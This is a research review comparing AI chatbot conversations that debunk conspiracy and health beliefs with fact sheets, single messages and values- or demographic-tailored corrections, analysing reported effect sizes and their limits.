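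"Facts and evidence" is a broad category that includes pointing out logical flaws and offering other explanations. A finer analysis, which counted individual claims across both 2026 experiments, found that each additional specific factual claim was associated with almost no extra change in belief (−0.003 points). Conversations with a larger share of logical inferences, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to stay silent for 50 years, did somewhat better, and those with a larger share of moral or political statements did worse. Together with the failure of the No Facts version, this suggests that a correction needs some relevant evidence but that adding more soon stops helping. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that having the right counterevidence is what matters. If so, knowing a person's reasons could help the model choose which evidence to use.

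Participants also explained in a sentence or two why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Those whose belief fell mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic; far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't changed often complained about missing sources or shallow answers. One wrote that the AI made claims "without comprehending my points and argument fully", which is a complaint about poor tailoring.

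These explanations can't be used to tell how much tailoring mattered, because the researchers' categories mixed it with other qualities. The category for evidence and logic also included remarks that the AI had addressed the person's doubts. Another category combined personalised answers with thorough ones and new information. A comment such as "it answered my question about the flag with a fact I didn't know" could fit either category.

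### One message instead of a conversation

The second 2026 experiment tested whether the back-and-forth is necessary. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and compared the standard conversation with a single tailored message. The model received the same information and instructions in both cases, except that it was told not to end the single message with a question. Participants who got the single message read the model's answer to their reasons but could not reply.

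Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message, compared with 14.6 after the conversation. Relative to the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Among people who began above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the conversation, 16.8% after the message, and 1.5% in the control group.

Maureen could read about the rod in a single message, but she would get no answer to her objection that the flag also ripples. In the experiment, answering such objections, together with the extra text that comes with a conversation, added an estimated 2.8 points, though the true figure could be close to zero. More people dropped out of the conversation (5.1%) than out of the single message (0.8%). Counting everyone who left as unchanged lowers the estimate to about 2.2 points.

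A single message is also much easier to deliver than a conversation with a chatbot. It could arrive as an email or a reply to a post, though someone would still have to find out the reader's reasons first.

### Evidence without tailoring was never tried

Every version that tried to correct a belief used the participant's own account of it. That includes the single message and Just the Facts, where the researchers told the model to address any specific claims the person had made "in detail". The model also received the person's reasons in the No Facts version and was free to refer to them.

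The No Facts result therefore shows that knowing someone's reasons achieves little when the model cannot use evidence to answer them. The experiments do not show how well evidence works when the model does not know the reasons. Testing that would have required a version in which the model received only the sentence "NASA staged the moon landings on Earth" and made the best general case against it. Everything Costello and colleagues found is compatible with either a small or a large gain from tailoring. If the general case had lowered belief by 10 points, tailoring would have added about 1 point in the first experiment. If it had lowered belief by 4, tailoring would have accounted for most of the effect.

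The idea that ordinary debunking fails because it doesn't address the believer's own evidence is reasonable, but the 2024 experiments didn't test it either. Other researchers have come closer to testing it by comparing tailored conversations with fact sheets.

### How much believers' reasons differ

Tailoring to stated reasons can help only if people who share a theory believe it for different reasons. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues provide direct evidence that they do in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, asked them to explain their belief, and used language models to sort the explanations into distinct claims.

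One theory holds that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the US population to win elections, and 112 participants discussed it. More than twenty of them made the most common claim, but 60% of the claims supporting the theory were each made by only one person. For the other five theories, that share ranged from 31% to 53%. A fact-checker writing for all these believers at once would miss many of their claims.

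This strengthens the case for tailoring, with two reservations. The sorting merged claims only if the wording alone differed, so it may have counted slight variations on an idea as separate claims, even though one good rebuttal would cover them all. A person may also mention an unusual reason that their belief doesn't depend on. Maureen might add that her cousin once met a NASA engineer who seemed evasive, but her belief rests on the flag, which a generic correction already addresses.

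Rabb and colleagues then assigned participants to three groups. The first discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second had an unrelated chat about working from home, and the third had the unrelated chat and then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat alone and by 9.3 points more than the chat followed by the message.

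The bare message revealed what the researchers hoped to find, so it helps rule out the possibility that participants were only trying to please them. It lowered belief by about 4 points, a figure calculated by subtraction. If that drop reflects a wish to please the researchers, some of the debunking conversation's effect may too, but most of it needs another explanation. The message was neither tailored nor backed by evidence, so we can't tell from it whether tailoring or evidence made the conversation work.

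The effect was less durable than in 2024. About five weeks later, 896 participants returned, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the initial effect remained. Belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up. The gap between the groups narrowed mainly because ratings in the control group fell in the meantime.

The conversation did not improve participants' overall view of Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. The conversation was somewhat less effective for those with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, who presumably most need such a correction.

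### Who changes their mind

Most personal characteristics that researchers have examined make only a modest difference. Costello and colleagues pooled the 2024 experiments with their second 2026 experiment and found a larger effect among people who trusted AI more, with each additional point on a seven-point trust scale adding about 2.1 points. But even people one standard deviation below average in trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

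People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, also tended to change their beliefs more. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.7 points more change, and people one standard deviation below average still changed by 12.2 points. The researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds. This is less likely because the treatment and control groups scored about the same.

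People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else. The earlier arguments may not have addressed their reasons for believing it, but those arguments may equally have been badly made or forgotten. People who remembered the earlier arguments as weak changed their minds less than others, perhaps because they dismiss good arguments too.

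The effect probably also depends on how important the belief is to the person. In the 2024 data, it was significantly smaller for theories that people considered central to their understanding of the world, and it was 5.8 points among those who gave the highest rating. In the second 2026 experiment, it was 9.8 points for very important beliefs and 14.7 for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

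### Does it matter that the messenger is an AI?

If people accept these corrections because they see AI as impartial, the same words should work less well when people think a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* with 955 participants, who each had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style.

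Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. There was no control conversation, so part of each drop might have happened anyway. The disguise was also imperfect. Of the people led to expect an expert, 45% clearly described a human in their comments, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

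Unlike Boissin and colleagues, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, that an AI reduced belief more when participants thought it was a person. Their 554 British and American participants held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 and had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Compared with a control conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies from the same instructions.

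Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which may explain the gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that participants who came to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31). But Ballot and colleagues also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been more trusting. The researchers found no differences in age, education or initial belief between the two groups, but they could not check for gullibility.

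Neither experiment suggests that the corrections depend on people deferring to a machine. At worst, the AI label makes the corrections somewhat less persuasive, but they still have a substantial effect.

### Health myths and a stolen election

The procedure has also worked on health beliefs that involve no conspiracy. In *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, Zhang, Cheung and Cheng assigned 292 British and American residents to one of two groups. One group had three rounds of conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about a health misconception they held, and the other had a conversation about the ethics of AI in education. Among those who discussed their misconception, agreement with it fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%, with effects above d = 0.90.

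These much larger percentages aren't comparable with the 20% from 2024, because a percentage depends on where the ratings start and how the scale works, and because many health myths are beliefs people hold out of habit and have no stake in defending. Zhang and colleagues also compared the tailored conversation only with an unrelated one, so their trial can't be used to determine how much tailoring contributed, either.

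*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a small study for a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, found almost no change. Conway recruited 25 people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the election. Fifteen discussed the election with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the other ten discussed which genre of music is best. In the election group, confidence rose by an average of 0.2 points out of 100, and the median change was zero.

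Conway attributes this partly to the strength of the belief, which involves party loyalty and moral conviction. That may be right, but the 2024 experiments found an effect of 10.6 points among people who believed in fraud in the same election. Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Conway's election group had 15 people, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either side of zero. The thesis is evidence against an effect as large as 10 points in this group, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

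The conversations themselves may explain more. Conway designed the chatbot to present counterevidence gently and ask open questions, and several participants noticed only the questions. One complained that "AI never gave me any facts to review and ponder", and another said the chatbot "didn't bring up anything specific". If most of the conversations went that way, they resembled those in the No Facts version, where belief fell by only 3.8 points. Conway's chatbot had each person's answers and referred to them, so this is another case where a personalised conversation without much evidence achieved little.

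### Who volunteers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer from an online panel. Costello and colleagues note that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, so the sample was not limited to people who wanted to discuss them. It still differed from the general public. In the 2026 experiments, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and fewer were Christian (45% against 62%).

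Some studies recruited even more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 40, and Ballot and colleagues accepted only people who had used chatbots before and had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. Boissin and colleagues used a panel with less committed members, and only 1,997 of the 8,274 people they recruited finished. The 2024 team tried a similar panel in a supplementary study and found an effect of 11.0 points, so the result does not depend on unusually conscientious participants.

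It is harder to know how deeply the participants held their beliefs. The researchers asked people to name a theory they found convincing, which someone can do without having thought about it for years. The most common topic in 2024 was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at about 15% of conversations, and Ballot and colleagues doubt that an event from 1963 has much bearing on most people's lives today. Ratings near 100 show confidence, but they do not identify people who attend meetings, run channels or have lost friends over the theory, and none of these experiments set out to recruit such people.

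Outside an experiment, people also have to choose to talk to the chatbot. The 2024 team put a public version online at debunkbot.com, where anyone can describe a conspiracy theory and have the model argue against it. According to *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), its users came from the part of the population least associated with conspiracy beliefs.

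## Tailored conversations against fact sheets and other generic corrections

Maureen could discuss the flag with a chatbot or read a page about the moon landings written for everyone. Several experiments have compared these two approaches on beliefs about political shootings, vaccines, psychology and elections. Conversations did clearly better in some experiments and no better in others. None of the experiments isolates the effect of tailoring, but they differ in what they kept the same between the conversation and the generic correction, so comparing them gives some idea of how much tailoring could add.

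### Where conversations did better

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two experiments with American adults, each run within days of a shooting. The first followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second followed the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. As in the earlier experiments, participants rated a model's summary of what they suspected. The analysis covers the 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment whose answers suggested a conspiracy belief. Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information about the event, with sources, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the model.

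The table shows how much further each rating moved after the debunking conversation than after the alternative. Brackets mark differences that are not statistically significant.

| Rating, 0 to 100 | Trump, against unrelated chat | Trump, against fact list | Kirk, against unrelated chat | Kirk, against fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | (−3.2) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
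| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | (+2.4) | (−0.1) | +5.1 | (+2.2) |

The conversation did better than the list on most measures of suspicion, but not on trust in the official explanation. The researchers point out that there was hardly an official explanation to trust after the Trump shooting. The Trump result is less secure because 32 people abandoned the debunking conversation and nobody abandoned the list. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged. When they instead assumed the worst about who had left, the Kirk result held, but they could no longer rule out that the conversation and the list were equally effective in the Trump study.

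*Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* reports a similar advantage among 743 vaccine sceptics. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%. A myth-busting fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. But the conversation and the sheet each cut agreement with misinformation about COVID vaccines by more than 6%, and neither changed people's wider scepticism about vaccines. The sheet may have corrected the myths it covered without addressing people's other reasons for doubt. The conversation helped most with people who doubted that vaccines work and did little for those who distrusted institutions.

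The largest advantage for tailored conversation, in points, comes from a study of myths about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked 375 people to rate 16 such claims and explain why they believed the one they rated highest. One group then discussed that claim with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a third chatted with the model about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, belief ended 36.6 points lower after the debunking conversation and 26.8 points lower after the passage, a difference of 9.8 points (interval 3.0 to 16.5). Both the conversation and the passage had far larger effects than those found for conspiracy theories, probably because few people have much at stake in the 10% myth.

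### Where leaflets and articles did as well

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, and health agencies recommend vaccinating children before they are likely to encounter it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose child had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. The parents first rated 13 possible reasons for not vaccinating. About a week later, some spent at least three minutes reading their own government's HPV material, and others spent at least that long with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was given the parent's top-rated reason. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and another kept each reply to three sentences or fewer. A control group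 got no message.

Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. The average was 27 at the start. The table gives the increase in this rating relative to the control group, again with brackets for results that are not significant.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | (3.3) | (3.7) |
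| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | (3.0) |

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot with the usual style was 1.4 points behind the government material, with an interval from 5.9 points behind to 3.2 ahead. The chatbot with short replies was 5.1 points behind, a significant difference. After 45 days, no group reported significantly more vaccinations than the control group, though that is a short time to arrange one.

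*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial with 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The conversation's effects were about 2 points larger, but neither difference was significant. Increases of more than 30 points were significantly more common after the conversation. The researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data, so it is only a hint that conversation helps a minority a great deal.

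Some HPV trials are more favourable to chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 beat a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that gave parents of middle-school girls two weeks of access to a chatbot. These parents were substantially more likely than parents who received nothing to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. This is rare evidence of a change in behaviour, but a leaflet might have had the same effect. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the three-country trial, makes this point in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't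 really a fair test."

Articles also did about as well as a chatbot in a study run before the 2024 US election. For *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write articles rebutting rumours about non-citizens voting, or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. They assigned 624 of 5,432 registered voters to read articles and the other 4,808 to a chatbot that covered the same content. Roughly half of each group got material on neutral topics instead. Everyone then read real news articles spreading the rumours and rated how far they agreed with them. The researchers call this prebunking, but Republicans' agreement averaged about 7 out of 10 beforehand, so for many participants it was a correction.

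The articles lowered agreement by 6.6 points and the chatbot by 2.9 (converted to a 0–100 scale). The articles' 3.7-point advantage falls just short of statistical significance. The chatbot raised confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately more than the articles did (2.0 points against 0.2), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Too few people read articles for the experiment to show which format is better, but the results don't support the researchers' prediction that the chatbot would have the stronger effect.

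### How long the difference lasts

Corbett and Tangen contacted their participants again after ten days and after two months. The conversation's lead over the textbook passage was 12.2 points at ten days and 8.1 at two months. The two-month lead was not significant, with an interval from 1.1 points in favour of the passage to 17.3 in favour of the conversation. The groups' averages hardly converged, although Corbett and Tangen describe them as converging. Among people who completed every survey, belief rose over the two months by 4.8 points in the conversation group and 4.3 in the passage group. The two-month result is uncertain, but it is not good evidence that the conversation's advantage had disappeared.

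The gap in belief between people who had the corrective conversation and the control group, who had an unrelated chat, shrank by 16.6 points, from 36.6 to 20.0. The control group accounted for 10 of those points, because its belief fell from 85.4 to 75.4 without any correction. Rabb and colleagues found the same pattern with antisemitic conspiracy theories.

The HPV results suggest that the government material did at least as well as the chatbots, but they leave unclear whether its effect lasted longer. After 45 days, only the government material had a significant effect relative to no message, and Scheffler quotes Guntuku as saying that its effect lasted longer than the chatbot's. But in direct comparisons, the material was ahead of the two chatbots by only 2.2 and 2.9 points, and neither difference was significant.

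Among vaccine sceptics, the conversation's effect on the intention to refuse a COVID vaccine had weakened a month later. For election rumours, the estimated effect after about a week was 4.8 points for the articles and 1.6 points for the chatbot, and the difference was again not significant.

The follow-ups to the two shootings can't show whether the conversation remained more effective than the fact list, because the researchers asked about new events instead of the original theory. They also combined the people who had read the list with those who had discussed cats and dogs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who answered questions about this second incident, those who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. There was no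 such carry-over in the Kirk experiment.

### How good was the generic correction?

The next table shows the immediate effect of each conversation and each generic text relative to a control group, in points out of 100.

| Topic | Conversation | Generic text | Generic text's effect as a share of the conversation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk theories | 7.5 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Trump theories | 7.0 | 1.4 | 19% |
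| Psychology myths | 36.6 | 26.8 | 73% |
| HPV, American trial, daughters | 7.7 | 5.5 | 71% |
| HPV, American trial, sons | 9.7 | 8.0 | 83% |
| HPV, three-country trial, usual style | 12.1 | 13.5 | 111% |
| Election rumours | 2.9 | 6.6 | 227% |

These shares are rough, especially for elections, and they mix beliefs with intentions. Even so, they clearly show that conversations had a large proportional advantage over the generic text only where that text had almost no effect.

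The fact lists about the shootings were weak corrections. They gave details of the attack, the suspect and the investigation, but did not mention the theories circulating, such as a staged shooting or an Israeli plot, or explain why they were wrong. Some of the facts could even encourage suspicion. For example, readers of the Trump list learned that the FBI had found little about the gunman's motives and that people were asking questions about security.

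The government HPV material was much better suited to its readers. The parents' highest-rated reasons included side effects (70 out of 100 on average) and the child not yet being sexually active (65). The Canadian version covers both, explaining that experts monitor the vaccine's safety and that it is best given before any exposure to the virus. When most people have the same few doubts, an agency can identify and answer them for everybody. Theories about Kirk's death were a week old and differed from one another, which makes a good generic correction harder to write.

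Corbett and Tangen's passages fall in between. Each dealt with the right myth, but the researchers designed them to address it indirectly, through a textbook-style scientific overview. Direct refutations generally work better, so a more direct passage might have narrowed the 9.8-point gap.

### Time, facts and effort

Even a well-written page may be at a disadvantage if people spend less time on it than on a conversation. The conversations about the shootings lasted 6.9 minutes on average, while a list of a few hundred words takes perhaps two minutes to read. But time can't fully explain the advantage of conversations, because Corbett and Tangen matched the length of their passages to the conversations and still found an advantage. More time also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the three-country HPV trial, parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the government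 material, but the chatbot did no better.

The conversation and the list can also differ in how much evidence they contain. In the Trump experiment, the model's instructions included rebuttals that were missing from the list, such as that there was no evidence of staging. In the Kirk experiment, the model could search the web to check facts and had instructions to make the strongest case it could, but the researchers gave it almost the same text that the other group read as a list. Most of its 6.5-point lead therefore probably came from how it used the facts. Someone who thinks the police arrested the wrong man can read on the list that the suspect's father recognised him in the FBI's pictures, but has to work out what that means for the theory, which the model can explain in a conversation.

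A model can also make mistakes that a list of checked facts avoids, particularly about events after its training. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Errors were rare on HPV, a more settled subject, where a separate AI model checked 15,559 claims from the larger American trial and rated 0.4% as medically inaccurate.

Conversations demand more effort, which could help or hurt. In the experiments on shootings and psychology myths, every group gave reasons for its belief before the correction, so although explaining a belief might make people question it, that can't account for the conversations' advantage. Replying to the model may still hold people's attention. Corbett and Tangen's participants rated their engagement at 84.9 out of 100 after the debunking conversation, 81.5 after the unrelated chat and 75.4 after the passage. Chatting evidently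 felt more engaging than reading, whatever the subject, and attentive people may take in more of a correction.

However, many people don't engage with the chatbot. In the election experiment, 31% of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages, and the 2.9-point estimate includes them. If the correction had no effect on the people who barely took part, its effect on the rest would be about 4.3 points, still below the 6.6 for articles. In the three-country HPV trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but never gave a final rating, compared with 9 in the group that read the government material. An agency choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet has to count these people, although their low participation isn't evidence about tailoring.

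### What is left for tailoring

The chatbots also differed in how much they tailored their responses. Linegar and colleagues' chatbot followed a fixed script, and its only information about a voter's concerns came from what the voter typed during the conversation. The experiment therefore mainly tested interactivity, and it found no clear benefit. The HPV chatbot in the three-country trial was given each parent's main reason, but only as an item from a list. "Side effects" could mean a sore arm or a frightening story about a neighbour's daughter. Parents could explain further, but they typed only 63 words on average.

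In that trial, conversations that relied more on listening and a personal approach were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate, and those that relied more on experts and evidence with higher intentions. The personal approach may not have lowered intentions, since parents who are already reluctant give the model more to respond to. The pattern is still consistent with the earlier finding that rapport adds little to a correction.

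Tailoring was more thorough in the experiments on shootings and psychology myths, where the model answered reasons that people had given in their own words. It could explain some of the 6.5-point lead over the Kirk list and the 9.8-point lead over the textbook passage. But interactivity could also have contributed to both leads, as could the list's lack of any argument in the first case and the passage's indirectness in the second.

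A rough calculation suggests that tailoring may account for only a small share of a conversation's effect. In the second 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message had 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, full conversations lowered belief in psychology myths by 36.6 points. A generic passage, based only on which myth the reader believed, lowered it by 26.8 points, or 73% as much. If back-and-forth matters as much for psychology myths as for conspiracy theories, a single tailored message would have lowered belief by about 28.9 points (79% of 36.6), about 2 points more than the generic passage. The true difference could be well above or below that, because the two experiments used different models and beliefs, and the 79% is itself imprecise.

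Some direct evidence supports tailoring corrections to people's stated reasons. Corbett and Tangen cite a 2022 study by Dersch, Renkl and Eitel of teachers' misconceptions about learning from multimedia. Texts that addressed each teacher's earlier answers changed their understanding significantly more than generic refutations did. Because both kinds of correction were texts, conversation doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers wrote the responses in advance, and a misconception about multimedia is very different from a belief that the government staged a shooting.

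None of these experiments made that comparison with a language model. Corbett and Tangen propose giving people scripts that contain the same information as a conversation but don't let them reply, and the researchers who studied the shootings suggest varying how much the model tailors its answers. Either experiment would be cheap because the model writes both versions. The main expense would be recruiting enough people to detect a difference of about 2 points.

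## Tailoring to values, political identity and demographic group

A fact-checker who can't ask believers for their reasons may still know or guess their party, age or religion. Tailoring a correction to these details usually changes the framing but not the facts, as in the version for Maureen that presents the moon landings as a story of American skill and courage. Researchers have isolated the effect of this kind of tailoring more directly than the effect of answering people's stated reasons, and most have found little or no gain.

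### Why the right values might help

The case for this kind of tailoring is that some false beliefs have become a sign of belonging to a party, so a correction can feel like an order to change sides. More evidence is unlikely to persuade people who reject it for that reason, but they might listen to an argument based on values they already hold. Researchers call this moral reframing. For example, a Republican who thinks the 2020 presidential election was stolen might read that local volunteers from both parties helped count the votes, and that calling them cheats is no way to treat people who serve their community.

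Beliefs about election fraud are closely tied to party. In a Gallup poll in September 2024, 84% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that the coming presidential vote would be accurate. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier corrections that failed. Fact checks of Donald Trump's claims about 2020 did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections. Another study successfully debunked specific claims about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona but did not change people's wider beliefs about fraud.

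Loyalty could explain those failures, but the corrections may also have been too brief. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by giving Republicans far more evidence without tailoring it to them. In the four days before the 2024 election, 871 conservative Republicans took an online course. One group studied about 24 modules on elections, on topics such as the chain of custody and voting by non-citizens. The other group studied the three branches of government. Both groups had an AI tutor to explain the material, and the researchers rewarded them for learning the facts but not for changing their beliefs.

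Among people who started with low confidence in American elections, the election course raised confidence by 14.7 points more than the other course did, on a 100-point scale. Confidence in the 2020 election rose by 15.2 points among those who had doubted that result. The effects persisted two weeks later. They were larger among people who knew more about politics, which fits poorly with the idea that well-informed partisans use their knowledge to resist unwelcome facts. The results also cast doubt on Conway's suggestion that party loyalty had protected the same belief from correction.

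The course used some framing, since it debunked false fraud claims from both parties. That may have made it easier for Republicans to accept, although it required no information about the individual reader. Few people would study 24 modules without a reward, so framing might still be useful in a short correction. But the claim that facts alone don't work isn't a sound reason to use it.

### Election fraud, with and without values

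Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. In the first, some participants had a conversation tailored to their stated reasons, much like those in the 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to persuade each person "based on their own reasoning".

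Other participants had the same kind of conversation, but the model also received a summary of their values, which they had described in their own words. The researchers told the model to work those values into its arguments naturally, without the person noticing. The instructions were otherwise almost identical, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of giving the model people's values as well as their reasons.

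GPT-4o told a third group that their belief was false, without giving evidence or reasoning. The table compares the groups on two ratings from 0 to 100. Participants rated how strongly they believed that fraud changed the result in 2020, and how certain they were of their own claim, as summarised by a model.

| Comparison | Difference in belief that fraud changed the result (95% interval) | Difference in certainty about own claim (95% interval) |
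|---|---|---|
| Reasons only, against bare denial | −3.7 (−6.2 to −1.3) | −4.1 (−6.7 to −1.5) |
| Reasons and values, against bare denial | −2.4 (−4.7 to −0.1) | −2.2 (−4.6 to 0.3) |
| Reasons and values, against reasons only | +1.3 (−1.2 to 3.8) | +2.0 (−0.8 to 4.7) |

On both ratings, belief ended slightly higher when the model also knew the person's values, though the differences could easily be due to chance. For belief in fraud, the interval is compatible with adding values making the correction up to 3.8 points worse, but at most 1.2 points better.

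The evidence for the values version is weaker than the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* suggests. The abstract reports that both conversations worked better than an unrelated control conversation and a simple statement that the claim was wrong. However, the researchers used the values version only in the first experiment, which had no control conversation. Its 2.4-point advantage over the simple statement is statistically significant in one analysis but not in another that compares all three groups with each other.

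The second experiment dropped the values version and added a control chat about cats and dogs. Compared with that chat, the conversation tailored to reasons lowered belief in fraud by 3.6 points and certainty about the person's own claim by 4.4. The 2024 experiments found a much larger drop of 10.6 points for the same belief. The approach of another election can't fully explain the small effect, because Stagnaro and colleagues found much larger changes within days of that election, using a far longer correction. That correction also raised expectations that the 2024 election would be fair by 8.5 points, while neither tailored conversation detectably changed whether people expected a fair count.

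There is also no sign that appealing to values helps most with the people most committed to the belief, as we would expect if threatened loyalty were the obstacle. Compared with bare denial, belief in fraud among participants whom Hopkins and colleagues classed as die-hards ended 3.3 points lower after the values version and 4.2 points lower after the version with reasons only.

The two tailored conversations may not have differed much, because people often reveal their values when they explain a belief. Someone who writes that "honest citizens deserve an honest count" has told the model something about their values in either version. The experiment therefore shows that a summary of someone's values adds little once the model knows their reasons. A fact-checker who doesn't know those reasons needs a different comparison, between a generic correction and the same correction framed for a group.

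### Explanations written for a demographic group

*MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), an early study with GPT-4, came closer to that comparison. Participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed of true and false headlines. Clicking on a headline opened a pop-up with a true-or-false verdict and a short explanation. To personalise the explanation, the researchers gave GPT-4 the headline, the verdict and a description of the reader's education, gender, race, age and politics. They asked for an explanation of fewer than 100 words that would appeal to such a reader without mentioning the type of reader it was for.

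One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, then a senior American health official. In the generic explanation, GPT-4 wrote that serious legal action against someone so prominent would have been widely reported in the national news. The version for a young, conservative, white man described in the prompt as "uneducated" left out that point, stated that there was no evidence, and added, "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." The second version is friendlier but gives the reader less reason to reject the headline.

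Readers found explanations that matched them more helpful, rating them 2.90 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 2.71 for generic explanations and 2.61 for mismatched ones. Matched explanations therefore had an advantage of 0.19 points over generic ones. Their advantage over mismatched explanations was 0.29 points, but about a third of that gap reflects mismatched explanations scoring below generic ones.

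The "matched" explanations fit their readers only partly. Gabriel and colleagues guessed each reader's characteristics from their answers to questions about social and political issues, then compared the guesses with what readers reported about themselves. They counted an explanation as matched if at least 40% of the guesses were right, which usually meant two out of five, and none scored above 60%. For example, an explanation for a white, educated, moderate man in his thirties would count as matched for a white, educated, liberal woman of 70.

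A stricter cut-off might have shown a larger benefit, since explanations with the highest score averaged 2.98. But the explanations all addressed either conservatives or white moderates, so the readers who happened to match them probably differed from the rest in other ways, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

A separate study with 157 participants measured how accurately people judged the headlines. Accuracy was 85.9% among readers of matched explanations and 76.7% in the comparison group. Gabriel and colleagues describe the comparison group both as people who saw non-personalised explanations and as people who saw misaligned ones. The second description seems correct, because 52 participants saw explanations written for an uneducated, young, conservative white man and the other 105 saw explanations written for an educated one, so nobody was left to read a generic version.

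The 9-point difference is therefore probably a gap between matched and mismatched explanations, not a gain over generic ones. In an earlier phase of the project, people who read generic GPT-4 explanations reached 93.9%. The participants and headlines were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that generic explanations work better, but it gives no reason to think they work worse.

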